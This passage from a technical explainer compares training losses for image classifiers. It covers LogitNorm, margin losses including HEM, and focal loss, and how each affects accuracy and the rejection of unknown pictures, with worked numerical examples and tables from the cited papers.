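Dividing by the length limits how low the loss can go. Every logit then lies between −1 and 1 before the division by τ, so the correct logit can exceed another by at most 2. Wei and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound for k classes:

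L ≥ log(1 + (k − 1) exp(−2/τ))

With ten classes and a temperature of 1, the bound is 0.797. No logit vector reaches it. The normalized vector has length 1, so if the correct logit is 1, every other logit must be 0, not the −1 that the bound assumes.

To find the minimum that a network can reach, consider the average lead of the correct logit over the others:

ẑ_y − (1/(k − 1)) Σ ẑᵢ, summed over the wrong classes

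This is the dot product of ẑ with a fixed vector that has 1 in the correct position and −1/(k − 1) in every other position. The fixed vector has length √(k/(k − 1)). Since ẑ has length 1, the dot product, and so the average lead, can't exceed √(k/(k − 1)). For any given average lead, the loss is lowest when the correct logit leads every other logit by the same amount. The attainable minimum is therefore

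L_min = log(1 + (k − 1) exp(−√(k/(k − 1)) / τ))

With ten classes, the correct class's normalized logit can exceed the next highest by at most 1.054. At a temperature of 1, the minimum loss is therefore 1.42, which corresponds to a probability of only 24% for the correct class. At a temperature of 0.04, the minimum loss is practically zero.

Wei and colleagues argue that a high lower bound on the loss can make training difficult, so they recommend a temperature well below 1. The bound can't be the whole problem, because adding a constant to a loss raises its lower bound without changing its gradient. A high temperature also gives good and bad answers nearly the same loss, as these figures for ten classes show.

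| Network's output | Loss at τ = 1 | Loss at τ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible lead for the correct class | 1.42 | 0.00 |
| Correct class tied with one rival, both far ahead of the rest | 1.73 | 0.69 |
| Largest possible lead for a wrong class | 2.47 | 26.35 |

At a temperature of 1, a tie costs only 0.31 more than a perfect answer, so training has little to gain from resolving it.

Face-recognition researchers had already encountered this problem. *CosFace* (2018) normalises feature vectors and multiplies them by a scale factor, which corresponds to 1/τ. The paper derives a lower bound on the scale factor needed for a classifier to reach a given confidence, and recommends a large value.

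Wei and colleagues searched temperatures between 0.001 and 0.05, using images of random noise in place of unknown pictures, and chose 0.04 for CIFAR-10. Spratling and Schütt also found 0.04 best for rejecting unknown classes in their preliminary tests. The search takes a lot of computation because each candidate temperature requires training a new network.

### Raw logits at test time

LogitNorm changes only the training. To score a new picture with the trained network, Wei and colleagues compute the MSP from the raw logits, without dividing by the length or by τ, so the length still affects the confidence score. Suppose a second picture has logits one third as large as the cat photograph's (1.67, 1, 0 and −0.33). The LogitNorm loss is the same for both pictures, but the MSP is 0.87 for the cat photograph and 0.54 for the second.

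In the 2022 experiments, length separated known from unknown pictures much better after LogitNorm training.

| Training loss | Average logit length, CIFAR-10 | Average logit length, house numbers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.2 |
| Cross-entropy with a penalty on length | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.1 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.0 |

The length of a logit vector limits how far the largest logit can lead the others, and therefore how high the MSP can be. With ten classes, a vector of length 1.48 can produce an MSP of at most 0.35, and one of length 0.49 at most 0.16. The cross-entropy network's vectors are long enough to allow an MSP above 0.999 for both kinds of picture.

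Normalising at test time as well would discard this information. *T2FNorm* (2023) tested this on a related method that normalises features instead of logits. With a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, skipping normalisation at test time consistently improved rejection. The researchers attribute the improvement to the difference in magnitude between known and unknown pictures, which normalisation hides.

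The loss doesn't directly train the network to give unknown pictures short logit vectors, since training includes no unknown pictures. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation: logit length is roughly proportional to feature length, and unknown pictures tend to have shorter feature vectors even under cross-entropy.

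Short logits also make the network underconfident. Wei and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy on known pictures. On CIFAR-10, it was 66.95% for LogitNorm and 3.20% for cross-entropy. The LogitNorm network labelled about 95% of the test pictures correctly, so its average confidence was probably around 28%. Dividing the logits by a suitable constant after training reduced the error to 0.41%, compared with 0.66% for cross-entropy with the same treatment. Replacing cross-entropy with LogitNorm requires a new rejection threshold, because the old one would reject nearly everything.

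### The 2022 results

For their main comparison, Wei and colleagues trained WRN-40-2, a 40-layer wide residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They averaged each result over five random seeds. They used the MSP for both losses, so only the training differed.

They tested each network on six sets of unknown pictures: Textures, house numbers, Places365, iSUN (natural scenes), and two versions of LSUN (also scenes), one cropped and one resized to fit the network's input. The table gives FPR95, for which lower is better.

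| Unknown pictures | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 64.13% | 28.64% | 84.11% | 70.67% |
| House numbers | 50.33% | 8.03% | 79.09% | 45.98% |
| LSUN, cropped | 33.34% | 2.37% | 67.94% | 13.93% |
| LSUN, resized | 42.52% | 10.93% | 82.21% | 68.68% |
| iSUN | 46.56% | 12.28% | 84.50% | 71.47% |
| Places365 | 60.23% | 31.64% | 81.09% | 80.20% |
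| Average | 49.52% | 15.65% | 79.82% | 58.49% |

On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm reduced FPR95 by at least 28 points on every out-of-distribution test set. Average AUROC rose from 91.55% to 96.91%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 94.75% to 94.69%. Average FPR95 also fell with two other network designs, from 47.74% to 15.82% with ResNet-34 and from 50.41% to 18.57% with DenseNet.

The improvement on CIFAR-100 varied much more across the sets of unknown pictures. House numbers and the cropped LSUN pictures accounted for about two thirds of the average reduction, while Places365 improved by less than one point. With the energy score, LogitNorm training slightly worsened FPR95 on Places365, from 79.72% to 80.73%. Even with LogitNorm, a CIFAR-100 classifier would have accepted more than half of the unknown pictures on average.

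The comparison also uses a score, the MSP, that suits cross-entropy poorly. When Wei and colleagues used the energy score instead for the CIFAR-10 network trained with cross-entropy, its average FPR95 fell from 49.52% to 26.82%. LogitNorm with the MSP still did better, at 15.65%, but its advantage shrank from 34 points to 11. All six test sets contain textures, digits or scenes, so the experiment provides little evidence about unknown objects that closely resemble the training classes.

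### What the alternatives achieved

Wei and colleagues also tested the penalty on logit length across all six sets. As on house numbers, it made rejection worse, raising average FPR95 from 49.52% to 57.62% and lowering average AUROC from 91.55% to 73.27%. When the penalty was strong enough to control the length effectively, training sometimes failed altogether.

GODIN is an earlier method that also involves normalisation. It calculates the cosine between a picture's feature vector and each class's weight vector, then divides the cosines by a number that the network learns to compute for each picture. At test time, it uses the largest cosine as the confidence score. Its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 25.24%, better than cross-entropy with the MSP but worse than LogitNorm's 15.65%.

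The GODIN comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalising logits instead of features, because the two methods also differ in their last layer and confidence score. The paper lists the confidence score used with LogitNorm as MSP in one place and ODIN in another. The 15.65% figure matches the paper's MSP result elsewhere, whereas LogitNorm's FPR95 with ODIN was 12.95%.

Wei and colleagues also varied LogitNorm's temperature on CIFAR-10, and the results agreed with their analysis of the lower bound, which favours small temperatures. Normalisation is therefore not enough without a suitable temperature. This matters for the dispute over how the method works.

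### Normalisation or temperature?

Wei and colleagues attribute the improvement in rejection to the normalisation. They argue that once the length of the logit vector no longer affects the loss, the network can reduce the loss only by turning the vector towards the correct class. The measured lengths and the failure of the penalty are consistent with this explanation. However, the main experiment compares cross-entropy at a temperature of 1 with LogitNorm at 0.04, so it changes both the normalisation and the temperature. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of why LogitNorm improves rejection.

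Spratling and Schütt credit the low temperature. At 0.04, the softmax is so peaked that the loss is almost zero once the correct logit is clearly ahead, so the network practically stops learning from that picture, as it does under a margin loss. They believe this keeps the network from growing ever more confident on pictures it has already learned.

They support the argument with calculated losses, including losses for the four sets of logits that showed the oddity in cross-entropy. The first class is again the correct one. The table gives their reported losses for cross-entropy and for LogitNorm at a temperature of 0.04, and adds the loss with only one of LogitNorm's two changes.

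| Logits | Cross-entropy, τ = 1 | LogitNorm, τ = 0.04 | Normalised, τ = 1 | Not normalised, τ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0, −0.1 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0, −0.7 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0, −3.5 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 2.58 |

Only the two low-temperature columns contain losses near zero, which supports the claim that temperature produces the margin-like behaviour. But these losses are for fixed logits, and a network's logits change during training. Cross-entropy at a temperature of 0.04 equals ordinary cross-entropy on logits 25 times as large. A network could cancel the effect by making the weights and constants in its last layer 25 times smaller, and it could still lower its loss by lengthening its logit vector.

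Normalisation blocks both routes, so the temperature determines how large the correct logit's lead must be, relative to the vector's length, for the loss to be low. Considering only the closest rival, the LogitNorm loss at a temperature of 0.04 falls below 0.01 when the lead exceeds about 18% of the vector's length. The cat photograph's lead is 34% of the length, so further training on it can reduce the loss by almost nothing. Under cross-entropy, the same loss requires a lead of 4.6, which the network can reach by stretching the logits without changing their direction. The margin-like behaviour that Spratling and Schütt describe therefore seems to depend on the normalisation as well as the temperature.

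Spratling and Schütt treat normalisation as secondary. They found that networks failed to train with cross-entropy at the small temperatures that worked for LogitNorm. They suspect this is because the loss becomes too large when the network is badly wrong, as it often is early in training. Normalisation limits how large the loss can get.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) provides separate evidence that normalisation can help. It compares two models that differ only in whether they normalise the output of an intermediate part of the network called a projector. Normalisation reduced the error in detecting unknown pictures from 68.93% to 65.10%. The improvement is modest, and the comparison is about projector outputs, not logits, so it doesn't settle what normalising logits does.

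An experiment that directly controls when learning stops could separate the explanations. One network would use ordinary cross-entropy but skip any training picture whose correct logit already exceeds the others by a set amount. Another would use LogitNorm at a temperature of 0.04 but rescale every picture's gradient to the same size, so that well-classified pictures kept changing the weights. The simplest experiment would train four networks, with and without normalisation at temperatures of 1 and 0.04, but it would be less informative. Two of the four would be hard to interpret because cross-entropy fails to train at 0.04 and normalised logits train poorly at 1.

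If LogitNorm's advantage comes from stopping, cross-entropy with skipping should reject unknown pictures about as well as LogitNorm, and LogitNorm should lose its advantage when learning continues. If the advantage comes from normalisation, skipping should do little for cross-entropy, and LogitNorm should keep most of its advantage even without stopping. Margin losses resemble cross-entropy with skipping, since they stop learning from an example once the correct class leads by a fixed amount, and they don't normalise the logits. Spratling and Schütt report that their margin loss, HEM, rejects unknown classes about as well as LogitNorm. This suggests a network can reject unknown classes well without normalisation, although HEM also differs from cross-entropy in how it combines the errors for different classes.

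## How do margin losses work, and what does concentrating on the largest errors add?

A margin loss requires the correct class's logit to exceed every other logit by a fixed margin. Once a training image meets this requirement, its loss is zero and it stops changing the network. Margin losses differ in how they combine the shortfalls, the amounts by which the lead over each wrong class falls below the margin. The most common one averages them all, including zeros, which can make the loss so small late in training that learning nearly stops too early. Spratling and Schütt's high error margin (HEM) loss averages only the larger shortfalls. Their tests suggest that its gain in accuracy comes mostly from leaving out the zeros.

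### The error for each wrong class

For a picture whose correct class is y, a margin loss first computes an error for every wrong class i:

eᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − z_y + μ)

where μ is the margin. The error is the amount by which the correct logit's lead over class i falls short of μ, or zero if the lead is large enough. For the cat photograph, with its logits of 5, 3, 0 and −1, a margin of 1 makes every error zero, because the cat logit leads by at least 2. With a margin of 3, the error for "dog" is 1 and the other two are still zero.

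Wang and Scott (2023), in *Unified Binary and Multiclass Margin-Based Classification*, show that cross-entropy and the main multi-class hinge losses depend on the logits only through such gaps. If dᵢ = z_y − zᵢ is the lead over class i, and n is the number of classes, the losses are:

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | log(1 + Σ exp(−dᵢ)) |
| Averaged margin loss | (1/n) Σ max(0, μ − dᵢ) |
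| Worst-case margin loss | the largest of the values max(0, μ − dᵢ) |

The sums and the maximum run over the wrong classes.

### Averaging the errors or taking the worst

In 1998, Weston and Watkins proposed a loss that adds up the errors for all the wrong classes. Dividing this sum by the number of classes gives the multi-class margin (MM) loss. Software libraries commonly provide a loss of this kind, such as MultiMarginLoss in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.loss*. Crammer and Singer's 2001 version counts only the largest error, which comes from the highest-scoring wrong class. Spratling and Schütt cite Crammer and Singer for the MM loss but give the averaged formula.

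Suppose a classifier has ten classes, the margin is 1 and the correct logit is 2. Four incorrect classes have logits of 2.2, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.1, and the other five have logits below 1. The errors for the first four are 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rest are zero. The MM loss is 2.4/10, or 0.24, and Crammer and Singer's loss is 1.2.

The two losses also have different gradients. The MM loss has a slope of 0.1 for each of the four rivals and −0.4 for the correct logit. Crammer and Singer's loss has a slope of 1 for the closest rival, −1 for the correct logit and 0 for the other rivals. In both cases, the slope for a violating class doesn't depend on how large its error is.

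The value of Crammer and Singer's loss shows whether the answer is right, which is an advantage over cross-entropy. If the answer is wrong, the closest rival's logit is above the correct one, so the loss is greater than the margin, μ. If the answer is right, the loss is below μ. Cross-entropy lacks this property, so it can assign a lower loss to a wrong answer than to a right one. The MM loss can do the same, although Spratling and Schütt write that it avoids this problem, and it does in their examples. With a margin of 0.5 and the first class correct, logits of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give a right answer and an MM loss of 0.30. Logits of 0.6, 0.7, 0 and 0 give a wrong answer but a loss of 0.15, because only one rival violates the margin.

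A loss is "classification-calibrated" if minimizing its average always minimizes the error rate too. Wang and Scott cite a result by Tewari and Bartlett that no convex loss based on the smallest lead, including Crammer and Singer's, has this property.

The problem arises with ambiguous pictures, such as a blurry photograph of a kind that people label "cat" 40% of the time, "dog" 30% and "fox" 30%. The best answer is "cat". With a margin of 1 and equal logits, Crammer and Singer's loss is 1 whichever label the picture has. If the cat logit is 1 higher than the others, the loss is 0 for the label "cat" and 2 for the other labels, so its mean is 1.2. Training therefore favours leaving the three logits tied. The averaged loss favours "cat" in this example, but with shares of 40%, 35% and 25% it favours a tie between the first two classes. Cross-entropy gets both cases right, because its mean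 is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal the shares. The weakness should matter less on datasets such as CIFAR-10, where most pictures have one clear label.

### Why the averaged loss nearly stops training too early

The MM loss has a practical problem: it averages the errors over all classes, so a single error has little effect when there are many classes. For example, if a classifier has 1,000 classes and a picture violates the margin for only one rival class, by 0.5, the other errors are zero and the MM loss is 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005.

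The slope shrinks as the loss falls. At the start of training, the logits are all similar, so nearly all 999 rivals violate the margin and the slope for the correct logit is about −1. When only one violation remains, the slope is −0.001. If the margin is 1 and that violation is 0.5, the correct logit leads its rival by 0.5. For the same image, the cross-entropy slope would be −0.38 if the other rivals were far behind, which is almost 400 times as steep.

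Averaging the loss over the batch, the group of pictures used for one update, weakens the signal further. If 127 of the 128 pictures in a batch already satisfy the margin, the slope from the remaining picture is also divided by 128. The network may still be misclassifying that picture, but the update hardly changes the network. Weight decay can make the problem worse because it shrinks the leads the network has already gained.

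Summing the errors instead of averaging them would not solve the problem. With plain gradient descent, summing is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step) by the number of classes. This would strengthen the late updates, but it would also strengthen the early ones, which are already about 1,000 times as strong. Spratling and Schütt reject summing because it produces very large losses early in training and makes the initial loss depend on the number of classes.

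### The HEM loss step by step

HEM keeps the hinge errors but combines them differently:

1. Compute the error for every wrong class, and set the error for the correct class to zero.
2. Take the mean of all n errors, including the zeros.
3. Drop every error below that mean.
4. Average the errors that remain, which gives the loss for the picture.
5. Average the losses of the pictures in the batch, leaving out those with a loss of zero.

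Steps 2 to 4 can be written as

L = (1/|K|) Σ eᵢ, summed over the classes in K

where K is the set of classes whose error is at least the mean, and |K| is the number of classes in it. In the ten-class example, the mean error is 0.24, so the errors of 1.2 and 0.9 remain and those of 0.2 and 0.1 drop out. The picture's loss is 1.05. If the batch contains three more pictures with losses of 0.2, 0 and 0, the batch loss is the average of 1.05 and 0.2, or 0.625. An ordinary average over the four pictures would be 0.3125.

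The threshold falls automatically during training. Early on, most classes have errors, so the mean is high and only the larger errors count. Later, most errors are zero, so the mean is close to zero and nearly every nonzero error counts. For the picture with one violation of 0.5 among 1,000 classes, the mean is 0.0005 and the HEM loss is 0.5, a thousand times the MM loss.

The loss sometimes rises when the network improves, because the set of remaining errors can change. Suppose a four-class picture has errors of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean over the four classes is 0.375, so the first two errors remain and the loss is 0.65. If an update lowers the middle error from 0.4 to 0.35, the mean falls to 0.3625 and the middle error drops out. The loss is then 0.9, although no error has grown. The training program treats the threshold as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the gradient doesn't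 include the effect of moving the threshold.

Spratling and Schütt saw this behaviour when they trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The HEM loss and the accuracy both fluctuated widely until the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. They also note that many images cause no weight changes late in training, and suggest that skipping them could save time.

### Between the two classical forms

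For any single picture, the HEM loss lies between the averaged loss, MM, and the worst-case loss, Crammer and Singer's. It can't be smaller than MM because dropping the below-average errors never lowers the average, and it can't be larger than Crammer and Singer's loss because an average never exceeds its largest member. HEM equals Crammer and Singer's loss when only one class violates the margin, and it equals the plain average over the wrong classes when they all have the same error.

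The gradients for the ten-class picture show the same relationship.

| Loss | Value | Slope for the correct logit | Slopes for the four violating rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM | 0.24 | −0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| HEM | 1.05 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Crammer and Singer | 1.20 | −1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Under HEM, the slope for the correct logit is −1 for any picture that still violates the margin, however many classes there are. The same is true of Crammer and Singer's loss, so it avoids dilution among the classes equally well. HEM may have an advantage because it can push down the logits of several close rivals at once. This should help most early in training, when hundreds of classes may violate the margin and Crammer and Singer's loss pushes down only one of them per picture. Spratling and Schütt did not include Crammer and Singer's loss in their comparison, so this advantage is untested.

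Averaging the errors from several rival classes has a small drawback, which is that a right answer can get a higher loss than a wrong one. If the first class is the true one and the margin is 0.5, logits of 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 give a wrong answer, with errors of 0.6 and 0.3 and an HEM loss of 0.45. Logits of 0.6, 0.59, 0.59 and 0.59 give a right answer but a loss of 0.49. HEM therefore doesn't fully remove this oddity, which Spratling and Schütt criticise in cross-entropy.

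### Choosing the margin

In theory, the size of the margin has little effect on which classes a network predicts. If the margin and all the logits double, every error doubles too, but the largest logit stays the largest. A network can therefore adapt to a larger margin by producing larger logits.

Spratling and Schütt tested different margins with a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy stayed at about 94% for margins spanning more than two orders of magnitude, but fell to 90.7% with a margin of zero. When they cut the training set from 5,000 images per class to 50, the network needed a larger margin to reach its best accuracy. They had expected this because a small training set fixes the boundary between classes less precisely, and a wider margin leaves more room for error.

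They turned these results into a rule:

μ = √(2000/N)

where N is the number of training pictures. This gives 0.2 for the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10 and 2 for the reduced set of 500. For ImageNet-1K, with about 1.28 million pictures, the margin is 0.04.

With this rule, users don't have to search for the best margin on each new dataset, but the constant 2000 comes from preliminary tests with one network and one dataset. The rule also uses the total number of pictures rather than the number per class, so CIFAR-100 gets the same margin as CIFAR-10 although it has a tenth as many pictures of each class. For training sets with classes of unequal size, a variant, HEM+, gives each class its own margin based on its number of pictures.

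The margin affects rejection more than it affects accuracy. A larger margin makes the network produce larger logits, which raise the maximum softmax probability for both known and unknown images.

### Which part of HEM raises accuracy?

HEM changes the MM loss by leaving zeros out of the averages and dropping errors below the mean. Spratling and Schütt tested the two changes separately on ResNet-18 networks, all with a margin of 0.2. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of clean accuracy over five training runs.

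| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MM | 93.79% ± 0.11 | 70.13% ± 0.19 |
| MM, ignoring zeros | 93.81% ± 0.23 | 74.94% ± 0.35 |
| MM, dropping errors below the mean | 93.78% ± 0.22 | 73.13% ± 0.26 |
| HEM (both changes) | 93.84% ± 0.19 | 74.95% ± 0.46 |

The four losses give practically equal accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, ignoring zeros raises accuracy by 4.81 percentage points. Adding the threshold then raises it by another 0.01 points, which is far less than the variation between runs and so isn't evidence of the small additional boost that Spratling and Schütt describe. The larger effect on CIFAR-100 supports the argument that dilution does more harm when there are more classes.

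Used alone, the threshold raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3.00 points, which dilution doesn't explain. The threshold turns more errors into zeros and still counts them in the average, so dilution should make the loss even smaller and stop learning even earlier. Concentrating on the larger errors therefore seems to help when the zeros are still counted in the average, and to add nothing once they are removed from it.

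The experiment measured only clean accuracy, so the threshold could still matter for rejection. It could also matter more on datasets with 1,000 classes, where an image can violate the margin for hundreds of wrong classes at once. Based on accuracy alone, a simpler loss that averages all non-zero errors would do as well as HEM.

### A mismatch between the formula and the table

The first version of the HEM paper, from January 2025, contains an inconsistency that affects anyone who wants to reproduce the loss. One of its examples has logits of 0.6, 0.3, 0 and −0.1, with the first class correct and a margin of 0.5. The errors are

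- 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.2 for the second class
- max(0, 0 − 0.6 + 0.5) = 0 for the third class
- max(0, −0.1 − 0.6 + 0.5) = 0 for the fourth class

The printed equations therefore give an MM loss of 0.2/4, or 0.05, and an HEM loss of 0.20, but the paper's table gives 0.11 and 0.45. Replacing the error with its square root produces the table's values, since √0.2 is 0.447 and a quarter of that is 0.112. The other examples fit the same pattern.

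| Logits | Errors | MM, equation | MM, table | HEM, equation | HEM, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0, −0.1 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0, −0.7 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0, −3.5 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 1.50 | 0.88 |

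The last row also shows that the square roots must have been taken before the threshold was applied. The square roots of the errors are 1.22, 0.71 and 0.71, and their mean over the four classes is 0.66. All three are above that mean, so HEM averages them and gets 0.88, as in the table. If the threshold had been applied first, only the largest error would remain and the loss would be 1.22.

Taking the square root of the hinge error e changes its gradient. The slope of √e is 1/(2√e), which is 0.5 for an error of 1, 1.1 for an error of 0.2 and 5 for an error of 0.01, while the slope of the plain hinge error is 1 in all three cases. The square root therefore gives the largest gradients to violations that are almost resolved, which would also work against early stopping.

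Taking roots would also weaken the emphasis on large errors that gives HEM its name. For the logits 0, 1, 0 and 0, the printed equation has a nonzero slope for only the highest-scoring wrong class, where the slope is 1. With roots, all three wrong classes have nonzero slopes, and the highest-scoring one has the smallest, at 0.14 compared with 0.24 for each of the other two.

The published equations and table don't show which form the networks were trained with. Spratling lists a revised version, *HEM: a margin-based loss for visual categorisation tasks*, as appearing in the proceedings of the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision, but its abstract contains no formula. If the training code takes roots, the results reported for "MM" also come from a different loss than the standard averaged one. Anyone implementing HEM from the equations should compare their version with the public code.

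### Focal loss

Focal loss, which researchers developed for object detection, also concentrates on hard cases, but it builds on cross-entropy. It multiplies the cross-entropy of each picture by a factor that shrinks as the picture becomes easier:

L = −(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y

where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class and γ controls the strength of the effect. With γ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. A common choice is γ = 2.

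Differentiating the formula shows that focal loss multiplies every slope of cross-entropy by the same factor:

(1 − p_y)^γ − γ p_y (1 − p_y)^(γ−1) log p_y

The table gives the loss and this factor for γ = 2. The third row is the cat photograph.

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Slope compared with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.87 | 122% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 60% |
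| 0.874 | 0.135 | 0.002 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.000001 | 0.03% |

An image the network already classifies confidently has almost no influence on the next update. But the loss's slope never reaches zero, so the logits can keep growing, though much more slowly than under cross-entropy.

Focal loss pushes probabilities less strongly towards extremes, which tends to reduce overconfidence. In *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Xiang credit Mukhoti and colleagues with finding that focal loss gives better-calibrated networks when combined with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant after training. Zhang and Xiang's own CIFAR-10 network trained with focal loss had a calibration error of 0.63% after temperature scaling, compared with 0.77% for cross-entropy. That network also had a different last layer, so the difference can't be attributed to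 the loss alone.

Better calibration doesn't guarantee better rejection. Zhang and Xiang trained WRN-40-2 networks on CIFAR-100 with both losses and tested them on the six sets of unknown pictures that Wei and colleagues used. They repeated the comparison with a cosine classifier, which computes its logits from cosines, as GODIN does. The table gives average AUROC for three confidence scores, followed by clean accuracy.

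| | Ordinary last layer, cross-entropy | Ordinary last layer, focal loss | Cosine classifier, cross-entropy | Cosine classifier, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.21% | 82.06% | 82.91% | 82.42% |
| MLS | 80.96% | 80.18% | 82.53% | 83.41% |
| Energy score | 81.08% | 80.13% | 75.55% | 81.30% |
| Clean accuracy | 76.56% | 75.85% | 75.36% | 76.72% |

With the ordinary last layer, focal loss improved AUROC by almost 6 points when the score was the MSP, but slightly worsened it for the other two scores. Switching the cross-entropy network from the MSP to the energy score would have given most of that improvement without retraining. When each network uses the best of its three scores, focal loss improves AUROC by only about one point and lowers accuracy by 0.7 points. With the cosine classifier, focal loss instead makes the MSP slightly worse and the energy score much better. These results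 don't support a general claim that focal loss helps a network reject unknown pictures.

### Hard classes and hard pictures

Online hard example mining selects difficult examples instead of reweighting them. The training program runs a batch through the network, computes the loss for each example, and updates the network's weights using only the examples with the highest losses. The method comes from object detection, where a detector examines a huge number of candidate regions, most of them plain background.

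HEM's threshold selects the hard classes for each picture, such as "dog" and "fox" for a photograph of a cat. This differs from hard example mining, which has a similar name but selects hard pictures within a batch. The table shows how the losses differ at each level.

| Method | Which wrong classes it pushes down | Which pictures it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | All, in proportion to their probabilities | All, but less from confident right answers |
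| Focal loss | All, in proportion to their probabilities | All, but very little from confident right answers |
| Hard example mining with cross-entropy | All, in proportion to their probabilities | Only those with the highest losses |
| MM | All that violate the margin, equally | Those with a violation, more strongly if many classes violate the margin |
| Crammer and Singer | Only the closest rival | Those with a violation, equally |
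| HEM | Those with errors at or above the picture's mean, equally | Those with a violation, equally |

Within a batch, HEM leaves out pictures that already satisfy the margin but doesn't favour the hardest of the rest. At least under the printed equations, a picture with an error of 0.01 produces as large a gradient on its correct logit as one with an error of 10. Cross-entropy already concentrates on hard cases at both levels, because its gradients depend on the probabilities. HEM therefore differs from cross-entropy mainly in stopping completely once a picture satisfies the margin, more than in focusing on hard cases.

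In *Sampling Matters*, Wu, Manmatha and colleagues (2017) studied embeddings, which are feature vectors trained so that similar pictures lie close together. They found that the choice of training examples is as important as the loss. When they selected examples based on the distances between them, instead of using the usual method, a simple margin loss outperformed the other losses.

Earlier researchers generally agreed that training on the hardest negative examples, the different-class pictures that the network places closest together, works poorly, according to Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020). They traced the failure of one widely used embedding loss to the way it handles these examples, and a simple change to the loss made training on them workable. Their result concerns embeddings, not classifiers with a fixed list of classes, but it suggests that the form of the loss can determine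 whether hard examples help or harm training.

### Mislabelled pictures

A picture can also be hard because its label is wrong. If the training set labels a clear photograph of a cat "truck", a good network will have a high loss on it. The loss alone doesn't distinguish this picture from a correctly labelled but unusual truck. A method that concentrates on high losses will therefore give more weight to labelling mistakes, and their share of the weight grows as the network learns the other pictures.

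If the cat photograph is mislabelled "truck", its logits give that label a softmax probability of 0.006. For this picture, focal loss with γ = 2 makes the slopes about 5% steeper than cross-entropy does, while it gives almost no weight to correctly labelled pictures that the model classifies confidently. Hard example mining puts even more emphasis on the mislabelled picture, which is likely to be among those it selects.

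HEM gives a mislabelled picture no more weight than other unsolved pictures, but its averaging creates a risk when few unsolved pictures remain. Suppose a batch of 128 CIFAR-100 pictures contains one mislabelled picture, which violates the margin for a single rival, and the network has learned the other 127. The slope for the labelled class is −1/12,800 under the MM loss, which averages over 100 classes and 128 pictures, but −1 under HEM. The averaging that prevents early stopping therefore also lets one wrong label determine the whole update, apart from weight decay and any momentum carried over from earlier batches.

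Cross-entropy falls between the two. Its slope for a badly mislabelled picture is close to −1 before averaging over the batch and about −0.008 afterwards. That picture may still supply most of the gradient, because the slopes for learned pictures are very small, but the step is much smaller than under HEM.

Two features could limit the harm. With HEM, the network stops learning from a wrong label once it has fitted that label by the required margin, whereas cross-entropy keeps making it more confident in the mistake. If the training code uses square roots, large errors also have smaller slopes. With a margin of 0.2, the cat logit's error for the mislabelled photograph is 5.2, and the slope of the square root there is only 0.22.

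Cao, Wang and colleagues combine a margin loss that accounts for difficulty with a filter for wrong labels in *An open-set image classification algorithm based on hardness-aware angular margin loss*. Spratling and Schütt tested HEM on training sets with very unequal class sizes, but not with deliberately corrupted labels. Training HEM and cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing, say, a tenth of the labels would show whether HEM's larger late updates outweigh the benefit of stopping at the margin.

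## Why does the best loss depend on how confidence is scored?

Each confidence score uses only part of what a network computes. The MSP depends on the gaps between logits, the MLS on the largest logit, and the nearest-neighbour score on the features. A network trained with a given loss can separate known from unknown pictures well by one of these scores and poorly by another, so switching scores can reverse the ranking of two losses.

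### HEM's margin and the two common scores

Spratling and Schütt found that HEM's margin, which hardly affects accuracy, does affect rejection. A larger margin made rejection with the MSP worse, but rejection with the MLS still worked.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends on the absolute size of the gaps between logits. If a ten-class network's top logit exceeds each of the other nine by g, the MSP is 1/(1 + 9e⁻ᵍ).

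| Lead, g | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6.8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.9996 |

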